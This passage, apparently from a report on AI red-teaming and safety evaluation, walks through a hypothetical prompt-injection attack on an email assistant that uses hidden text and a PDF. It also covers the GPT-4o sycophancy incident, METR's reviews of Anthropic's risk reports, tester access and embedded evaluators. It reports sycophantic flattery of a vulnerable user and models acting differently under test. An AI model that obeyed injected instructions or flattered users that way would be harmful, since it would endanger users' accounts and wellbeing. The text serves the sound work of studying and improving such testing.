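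They then disagree about severity. The product manager points out that the attack fails nine times in ten. The tester replies that a criminal can request the password resets himself and send the same email to 10,000 users, which would give him about 1,000 accounts. A written severity scale would help if it accounted for how many people an attack can reach. Without one, a junior tester under the kind of pressure Ren and colleagues described may accept the manager's rating.

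Next, no team wants to be responsible for fixing the problem. The team that trains the model thinks the email team should remove hidden text, while the email team thinks the model shouldn't follow instructions from strangers. Both have a point, and the report can go unresolved until launch day.

Suppose the email team takes responsibility for the finding and removes hidden text from incoming messages. The tester also wanted the assistant to ask the user before forwarding anything, but the product manager rejects this because it adds a click. Someone has to accept the remaining risk. A promise to "look at it in the next version" doesn't fix the problem or count as accepting the risk. The record should include what the person who accepted the risk knew and when the decision expires.

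The tester runs her attack another 40 times and it never works. This is good evidence that the success rate has fallen below the old 10%, although an attack that works 7% of the time would still fail 40 times in a row about one time in 20. She then moves the instruction into an attached PDF, and the assistant follows it. The email team's fix had blocked her example without correcting the underlying fault. With the launch a day away, the company may well log the PDF attack as a new finding and send it back to the first step.

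Now suppose nobody tried this before launch, and six weeks afterwards a customer loses £3,000 from her bank account. Her loss makes the severity much harder to dispute, but the failure is harder to reproduce because she has deleted the email, the company has updated the model twice, and privacy rules may prevent engineers from reading her mailbox. Nobody may even try to reproduce it if a support agent decides that she had a weak password and closes the complaint.

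If the complaint does reach an incident team, the team can turn off forwarding before an engineer reproduces the attack or anyone understands the cause. It also already has someone on call to take responsibility for the problem. But a company that leaves forwarding on while it investigates has accepted the risk, often without anyone formally approving it. Retesting is also easy to neglect, because the complaints and the pressure stop once forwarding is off. A month later, the company may restore the feature with a filter that blocks only the wording the first criminal used.

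### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about a GPT-4o update before it launched, but nobody supported those doubts with a failure that others could reproduce.

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

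OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the few users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

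The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as it wanted. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. It began the rollback on Monday 28 April and published its account of what had gone wrong on 2 May.

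OpenAI said that the model, besides complimenting users excessively, had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, one of whom told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

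The favourable A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for them.

Hindsight also makes it easy to give the testers too much credit. OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about every other update, ignoring them was more reasonable than it now seems.

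OpenAI nevertheless said the launch was "the wrong call". In response, it promised to let qualitative signals about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also said that it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish each update's known limitations.

Three months later, Georgetown Law could not establish whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions. The company had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the April launch and what score the update would have needed to pass.

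OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because the model's failings were behaviour problems of the sort OpenAI had promised to treat as blocking. But OpenAI also had poor test results, so the decision didn't rest on impressions alone. The promise is harder to keep when the numbers look good, users are happy and a few experienced people are uneasy. Outsiders would rarely hear about a launch that OpenAI postponed for that reason.

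### Thresholds and expert judgement

A company can decide in advance what result will stop a launch. For example, it might refuse to release a chatbot that endorses more than 5% of a set of dangerous plans. People agree on the limit before they know which model will exceed it or whose launch it will stop, so they have less reason to bend it. A tester who finds that a model endorses 8% doesn't have to be senior or persuasive to stop the launch. An auditor can later check whether the company followed its rule. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity worked roughly this way for GPT-6 Astra.

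However, a threshold covers only what someone thought to measure. None of the deployment evaluations for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so no score could have blocked the update for it. Developers may also train a model until it barely passes, without removing the underlying fault.

Experts can notice a problem that no test covers. Someone who has talked with ten versions of a model for hundreds of hours may sense a change long before she can describe it, and a company that waits for a test result makes no use of that experience. But a report that the model seems "slightly off" gives a product manager nothing specific to fix, and he can dismiss it as a matter of taste. Experts also raise false alarms. Suppose a company prepares 50 updates, two of which have a serious fault, and its experts are uneasy about both of these and about five of the sound ones. If every alarm cancels an update,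 the company loses five good updates to stop two bad ones, and it will probably soon stop listening to its experts.

If an alarm instead delays the launch by three days while testers investigate, the company loses 15 days to false alarms across all 50 updates. That is a short delay for catching two serious faults. The experts would spend each delay trying to back up their unease with evidence that others can check. For GPT-4o, they could have started with the transcripts that bothered them and written 100 messages in which users describe bad ideas. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading could then have compared the old model's answers with the new one's. If the old model had endorsed 10 of the ideas and the new one 35, the company would have had a reproducible failure and the start of a permanent sycophancy test.

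The testers might have missed the problem anyway, since some of them were thinking about tone. Three days may also be too short to find a fault that appears only in long conversations. When time runs out without a clear result, someone has to decide and write down the reasons. A company can still combine the two kinds of evidence by letting a failed threshold block a launch without further argument and letting a serious expert concern delay it for tests. A good average score shouldn't be enough to dismiss that concern, because the score may not measure the problem the expert is worried about.

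Thresholds also stop being useful once models score too highly for the tests to show how close they are to a dangerous level. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that point on most of the company's autonomy evaluations, so Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its own staff instead.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In the risk report it published that month, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It said the model was not close to fully automating AI research, and its main evidence for this was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic said it understands AI research better than other fields and treats it as an early proxy for them, so it considered the risk low in those fields too.

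The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

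In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May 2026, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR grades each objection. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, while a "minor" one is very unlikely to change the conclusion.

| Objection | METR's grade | What METR wanted |
|---|---|---|
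| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | An option such as "below 1%", or any percentage |
| Employees may misjudge how much AI affects their work | Significant | Other evidence, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency |
| Anthropic didn't argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | An explicit argument, ideally with evidence from several fields |
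| The report considered only full automation | Significant | Attention to large speed-ups that come earlier |
| One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up | Significant, in the original review | An accurate description of the result |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Neutral wording |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | A larger sample |

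The first objection alone shows how little the survey could establish. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

METR's doubts about self-reports came from its own experiments. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. In an update, METR (2026) warned that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

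The objection about full automation is to the report's logic. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, people might still choose the direction of the research. Opus 4.6 would not then have automated the whole job, but AI progress could have become much faster, which could bring about the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Neither the review nor the underlying evidence gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw the model, so the finding concerned only the quality of the company's argument.

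During the review, Anthropic answered questions and shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR then expected the company to clarify that an employee had never directly answered the main question, and to add the word "modest" to the description of the improved tools. These points were the easiest to settle because both sides could compare the report with the survey, but the corrections would not make the survey better evidence.

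Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

### The August report and METR's second review

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based evaluations had saturated by then.

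Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research. Rodriguez describes the threshold in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. A threshold based on speed addresses METR's complaint that the February report had considered only full automation, whether or not that complaint prompted the update. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

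METR also got much better access for its review of automated research than for its first review. The first covered a different section of the August report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and METR used only the internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls that review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic again had the right to veto it. For the second review, METR spent 11 weeks working with internal data, unreleased models' test scores and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

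On 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR had criticised the company's evidence but accepted its conclusion. This time it also questioned part of the conclusion.

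According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own benchmark index. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, much as it had the February survey.

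Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded the same day, saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report in the coming weeks assessing the company against its own policy. This was a more substantial response than the two wording changes METR had expected in the spring.

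### Why an argument is harder to settle than a failure

If a tester and an engineer disagree about whether hidden text in an email can steal a password, they can send the email another 100 times. Anthropic and METR can't use repeated trials to find out whether Opus 4.6 will cause a catastrophe. They have to judge how much each piece of evidence counts, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

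Even researchers in the same organisation can draw different conclusions from the same published figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to infer from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as it had been before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

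Better data may not settle the matter either. If Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one, METR's best estimate of 1.9 times the normal pace falls just below it, with a confidence interval that extends well to either side. If only the acceleration caused by AI counts, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the figure drops to about 1.7. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow, which METR thinks is possible, the comparison exaggerates the acceleration. None of these choices is obviously wrong, so a company under pressure can usually find one that keeps it below the threshold.

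Readers outside the company are in an even worse position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster. This is a serious reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR, in turn, acknowledged after an earlier review in 2025 that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer who tried to game them.

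Arguments also take time, and the models change in the meantime. METR officially began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its review two months later. The review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

Plain facts can change a risk rating much faster. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then retroactively raised its estimate of one of the risks from chemical and biological weapons. It was clear that the filters had been off, even though people could still argue about how much harm that might have caused.

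In some disputes, a developer and its reviewer can agree beforehand on what would change the risk rating. Before the next staff survey, for example, Anthropic and METR could agree that the company will stop calling the risk "low" if more than two of 40 employees put the chance above 10%. They could still disagree about whether employees are good judges, but neither could choose the cut-off after seeing the answers.

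## Staff, time and access that testing needs

METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data before concluding that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days and couldn't draw a firm conclusion about its alignment. The two groups asked different questions, but what testers can establish depends on how many of them there are, how long they have and what the developer lets them see.

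### Campaigns before a launch, queues after it

Testing before a launch is usually short and intense. The email assistant that obeyed instructions hidden in white text is an example. To find that flaw in three weeks, a company needs someone who knows how criminals take over accounts and thinks of the password-reset trick. It also needs an engineer who can write a program that sends 1,000 variations of the trick and keeps the logs. Both need access to the unreleased assistant, connected to test mailboxes so that it has email to forward.

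Testing for different dangers requires different experts. A virologist can judge whether an answer about growing a virus would work in a laboratory, but a security engineer might not be able to tell. The virologist probably has another job, so the company has to book her before it knows exactly when the model will be ready. If the checkpoint arrives a week late and the launch date stays the same, she has a week less to test it.

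After release, reports of flaws keep coming for as long as people use the product. Anthropic takes reports of security flaws through a form on its website, runs private bug bounties through the company HackerOne, and updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. Someone has to sort the reports by urgency, which is called triage. If 400 reports about the email assistant arrive each week and each takes 15 minutes to sort, triage takes 100 hours, or the full working week of two and a half people. If 20 of those reports need a day's investigation each, the company needs four more people. Repairing the flaws and attacking the repaired version take further time.

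For this work, the company needs permanent employees who know the product, can read its logs and are on call at weekends, rather than the virologist invited back for a fortnight.

### How many people do this work

Developers publish little about the size of their red teams. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly releases a headcount, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's reorganisation of its Preparedness work in July 2026 left more or fewer people testing for catastrophic risks. Job descriptions are easier to find. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, published in December 2024, describes Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had run thousands of tests on the company's newest model that October. Logan Graham led the team and had to work out when a model was too dangerous to release, and Newton Cheng ran cybersecurity testing.

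Figures are more often available for outside testers than for a company's own staff. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4o give the number of external experts who took part. METR lists its exercises with their dates, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives the figures for the investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

| Exercise | Outsiders | Time |
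|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before its release in March 2023 | More than 50 | Varied |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More than 100 | Early March to late June |
| Attack on Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, published March 2026 | 1, from METR | Three weeks |
| Investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, published August 2026 | 3, two of them from METR | Six days on site |
| Attack on OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, published October 2026 | 2, from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks |

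The largest groups may not have done the most work, because an expert who spends one afternoon with a model adds as much to the headcount as one who spends a month. One METR employee at Anthropic found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

### One red team for 100 products

Microsoft set up a central AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of the team's operations, which covered over 100 products. The team begins each operation by asking what the system can do and where people will use it, so that it doesn't have to try every known attack on every product. A made-up fact is far more dangerous in a summary of a patient's records than in creative writing, even if the same model is used for both.

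The team also records each finding in the same format, listing the system, the person attacking or using it, the technique, the weakness and the resulting harm. Testers can then check whether a weakness in one product exists in another. Some of the weaknesses are old software flaws. In an application that processed video, the team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, which let an attacker upload a specially made file and cause the server to contact internal systems it should never have reached. A tester who only chatted with the model would have missed this, so the team needs conventional security engineers as well as people who are good at jailbreaks.

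A central team can afford specialists that a single product group can't. If each of 100 products needs a chemist for two days a year, the total is 200 days, enough to employ one full time. But launches tend to bunch together, and if ten of those products are due out in the same two weeks, the chemist has one working day for each instead of the two it needs.

While Microsoft was developing its Phi-3 small language models, its red team attacked them and the developers retrained them over several rounds. The central red team needs this continuing contact with developers because it usually knows a product less well than they do. This account comes from Microsoft's own paper, which gives the number of red-team operations but not the number of launches delayed by their findings.

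### How OpenAI chooses and briefs outsiders

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal, Lampe and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's method. Staff start with a threat model, which lists the ways a system might cause harm and the people it might affect. They then look for testers with relevant knowledge, and also consider factors such as which languages the testers speak and where they live.

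Next, OpenAI decides which version to give testers. They can use an early checkpoint, with few safeguards, to see what the model can do, or a late one to see whether the safeguards work. The interface also affects what they find. Programmers can send thousands of requests through an API, but someone using the ordinary app is more likely to run into the problems customers will have.

Testers receive written instructions that explain the model, its existing safeguards, the subjects OpenAI most wants them to examine and how to record what they find. A good report includes the full exchange with the model, the type of harm and a rating of its severity.

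OpenAI began testing GPT-4o with ten people, who tried single exchanges with an early checkpoint. By the last phase, 65 people were holding long spoken conversations with near-final versions in the phone app. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May but was still holding back the new voice feature that these testers were using.

The method's obvious weakness is that the company chooses both the testers and what they test. If nobody at OpenAI thinks of sycophancy, the company may not recruit anyone who would look for it. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access can give a tester's business an advantage over its competitors, and that detailed reports of dangerous answers can themselves be dangerous. They add that as models improve, fewer people know enough to tell whether an answer is right.

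### What machines have taken over

Developers have automated much of the repetitive work. In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, a free tool for automated attacks. In one exercise, it generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers within hours. Microsoft said this would otherwise have taken weeks. By October 2024, Cheng could start a thousand copies of a model with one click and set each to hack a simulated target.

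OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also describes using AI agents to look for ways to make another model misbehave. OpenAI reruns fixed tests on each new version, including tests of whether a model gets around restrictions or hides problems from users. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour.

People still have to decide what to look for and work out what a result means. In one study, OpenAI compared models' behavior in tests and in real use. Models that reasoned a lot about how a test would grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since one might expect a model to behave best when it knows it is being tested. The tests were still useful, because models that scored better in them also tended to behave better in practice. But a company that relied only on the scores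 would have overestimated how often those models ignored warnings.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows the risk of automating too much. Its three researchers had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. The agents ran on some of the strongest models available in August 2026.

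Automated attacks can also create work. If a program holds 100,000 conversations with a model and flags 2% of them, someone has to check 2,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, that takes one person about four weeks. Reading a random sample is faster but may miss a transcript that shows something new.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also think people will still be needed to test models in unfamiliar languages and cultures, and to judge how a chatbot should answer someone in distress. An automated grader may detect that the answer included a helpline number but miss that the answer was cold or badly timed.

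### Working with harmful material

Some of this work is upsetting. A red teamer who tests whether a chatbot will encourage violence against a partner may spend a morning writing as the violent partner. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle, Kornfield and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming differs from content moderation because moderators look at what other people have written, while red teamers have to write the cruel messages themselves and keep prompting until the model produces similar text. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing coping practices from actors, who have routines for leaving a role behind at the end of the day, and from therapists and war photographers.

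In their papers, both companies accept some responsibility for this. Microsoft's paper recommends that testers be free to stop when they need to and have access to mental health support. OpenAI's paper also mentions fair pay and informed consent, so that people know what they are likely to see before they agree to take part.

Such protections affect how many people a company needs. Suppose a product requires 300 hours of testing with violent material, and nobody should do more than three hours of it a day. The testing then takes 100 person-days, so if the launch is ten working days away, the company needs ten testers. Four could finish in time by doing eight hours a day, and a manager under pressure may be tempted to allow that. Software can reduce the exposure by blurring images or scoring answers, but people still have to check some of its decisions.

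### From six months to a few days

A 2025 Financial Times report contrasted GPT-4's six months of testing with the few days allowed for newer models such as o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two other complaints from the report.

One complaint was about fine-tuning tests, in which testers retrain a model on specialised material to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. These tests need custom data and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run them only on older and weaker models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The other complaint was that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints of its models rather than the versions it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

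OpenAI denied that safety had suffered, citing automation and saying that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning tests. A few months later, it ran such tests on gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

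The contrast between six months and a few days is probably somewhat exaggerated, because it compares the longest period anyone had with GPT-4 to a short one for o3. OpenAI was also inventing many tests in 2022 that it could rerun in 2025. But rerunning old tests would not have uncovered the capabilities that took testers two months to notice in GPT-4.

A year later, in July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The EU's code of practice gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations.

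Adding people only partly makes up for a short testing window. Fifty testers working for one week put in 2,000 hours, roughly what one person works in a year. They can cover a long list of known attacks, but only the person with a year can realise a month later that they misunderstood the model and try something else. Many people also can't work productively on a problem that depends on one person's idea.

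### Shared access and the price of computing

Many outside testers can't make full use of even a short testing period. Axios found that they often share a single endpoint, the address to which their programs send requests, and that the developer limits how many requests it accepts.

Suppose an outside group wants to run 300 hacking tasks ten times each, and each run takes 200 requests. The group needs to send 600,000 requests in total. If the endpoint accepts 100 requests a minute, the group can finish in a little over four days. If it shares that limit equally with four other groups, it needs almost 21 days.

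In five days, the group can complete only about 720 of its 3,000 runs, enough to try each task twice. If the model misbehaves on a task in one run out of ten, two attempts will miss the problem 81% of the time, compared with 35% for ten attempts. A mistake in the test setup might also use up two of the five days before anyone noticed. The developer could make the five days more useful by raising the limit, without delaying the launch.

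Computing is expensive as well. When GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's imitation company network, the median run cost $429, so 100 runs at that price would cost about $43,000. As models become able to work for longer, testing their limits takes longer and each run costs more.

Some test material is also hard to buy. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. OpenAI built its 20-flaw test for Astra from public flaws, which is much cheaper, but later models may learn about those flaws in training.

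The kind of access testers have matters as much as how often they can use the model. A group that can only send requests and read answers has to guess at things it could see directly by reading the model's chain of thought or testing with the classifiers off.

Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful with deeper access. They can't recall an unreleased model once it is stolen, and attackers target evaluators too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. This risk is lower when evaluators work at the developer's offices on its computers, which is one argument for inviting them inside.

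### Staying on the developer's good side

In the United States, outside evaluators mostly depend on companies choosing to give them access. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. He thinks the short testing periods, restricted access and high costs all result from this dependence.

Independent funding can pay for staff and computing, but an outside tester still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but according to its *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and free use of their models.

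An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the developer won't invite it back. The developer can exclude it without making any threat, by inviting a friendlier group and saying it wanted a fresh perspective. Readers rarely learn about this pressure, because an evaluator that has softened its wording is unlikely to say so.

An evaluator that criticizes a company doesn't always lose its access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much greater access than before. But METR is unusually well known, and Anthropic had by then made a public promise that it could keep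 only with a credible partner.

### METR's employees inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave them laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its risk assessment teams.

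METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can still remove certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR did not have this freedom in the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed its entire review.

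The arrangement is the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. At the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish them. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only group at the top level, where Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

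Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice. Krell expects six people to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, when they must also design their own tests.

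If 500 researchers each wrote two pages a week, the six evaluators would have 1,000 pages to read between them, or about 167 each, which illustrates his worry about volume. In practice they would read selectively and ask employees what was worth reading, which is why contact with staff is so valuable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

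A small team can still make serious discoveries, as METR's single tester did in March. Krell accepts this and says two auditors in a large organisation will find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. But if six people reported nothing about the rest of Anthropic, that would be weak evidence that the rest is safe. Krell still prefers having the arrangement to not having it, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

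Permanent access would help a small team because it wouldn't have to relearn the company's systems for each review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends that such work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disagreements.

### What OpenAI has done about its pledge

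Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Ten days later, the company published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle would give a developer time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

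Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. The team will have much narrower access than an employee has. OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning, and will let the team query intermediate checkpoints. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

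Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, where it can also raise disputes. Reporting to the committee could be more useful than the public report, because the board can overrule the chief executive.

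| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | What the team needs to assess four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees; OpenAI must be informed about others | Researchers approved in advance |
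| Publication | No approval needed; limited redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | Results for released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

Von Arx also objected that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR, which is studying one training run, had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour instead. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

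Three safety employees recently fired by OpenAI said that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reportedly fired the three over how they shared information while working with outsiders, and thezvi fears that this will make other employees wary of talking to the new assessors. The three may judge OpenAI harshly because they have just lost their jobs, but Transluce, which had accepted OpenAI's terms, agrees with them on the main point.

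In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he said the company had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said Apollo had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and could ask for more.

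Researchers at Nightingale expect that, under the current terms, Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how serious the dispute is. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. A similar account from Apollo would make it much easier to judge who is right.

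## Whether public release is the right deadline for testing

Apollo's dispute with OpenAI is about access to a model's training, before the model is released. In a post that Axios quoted in July 2026, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart model with the wrong aims would already do damage during training or internal tests.

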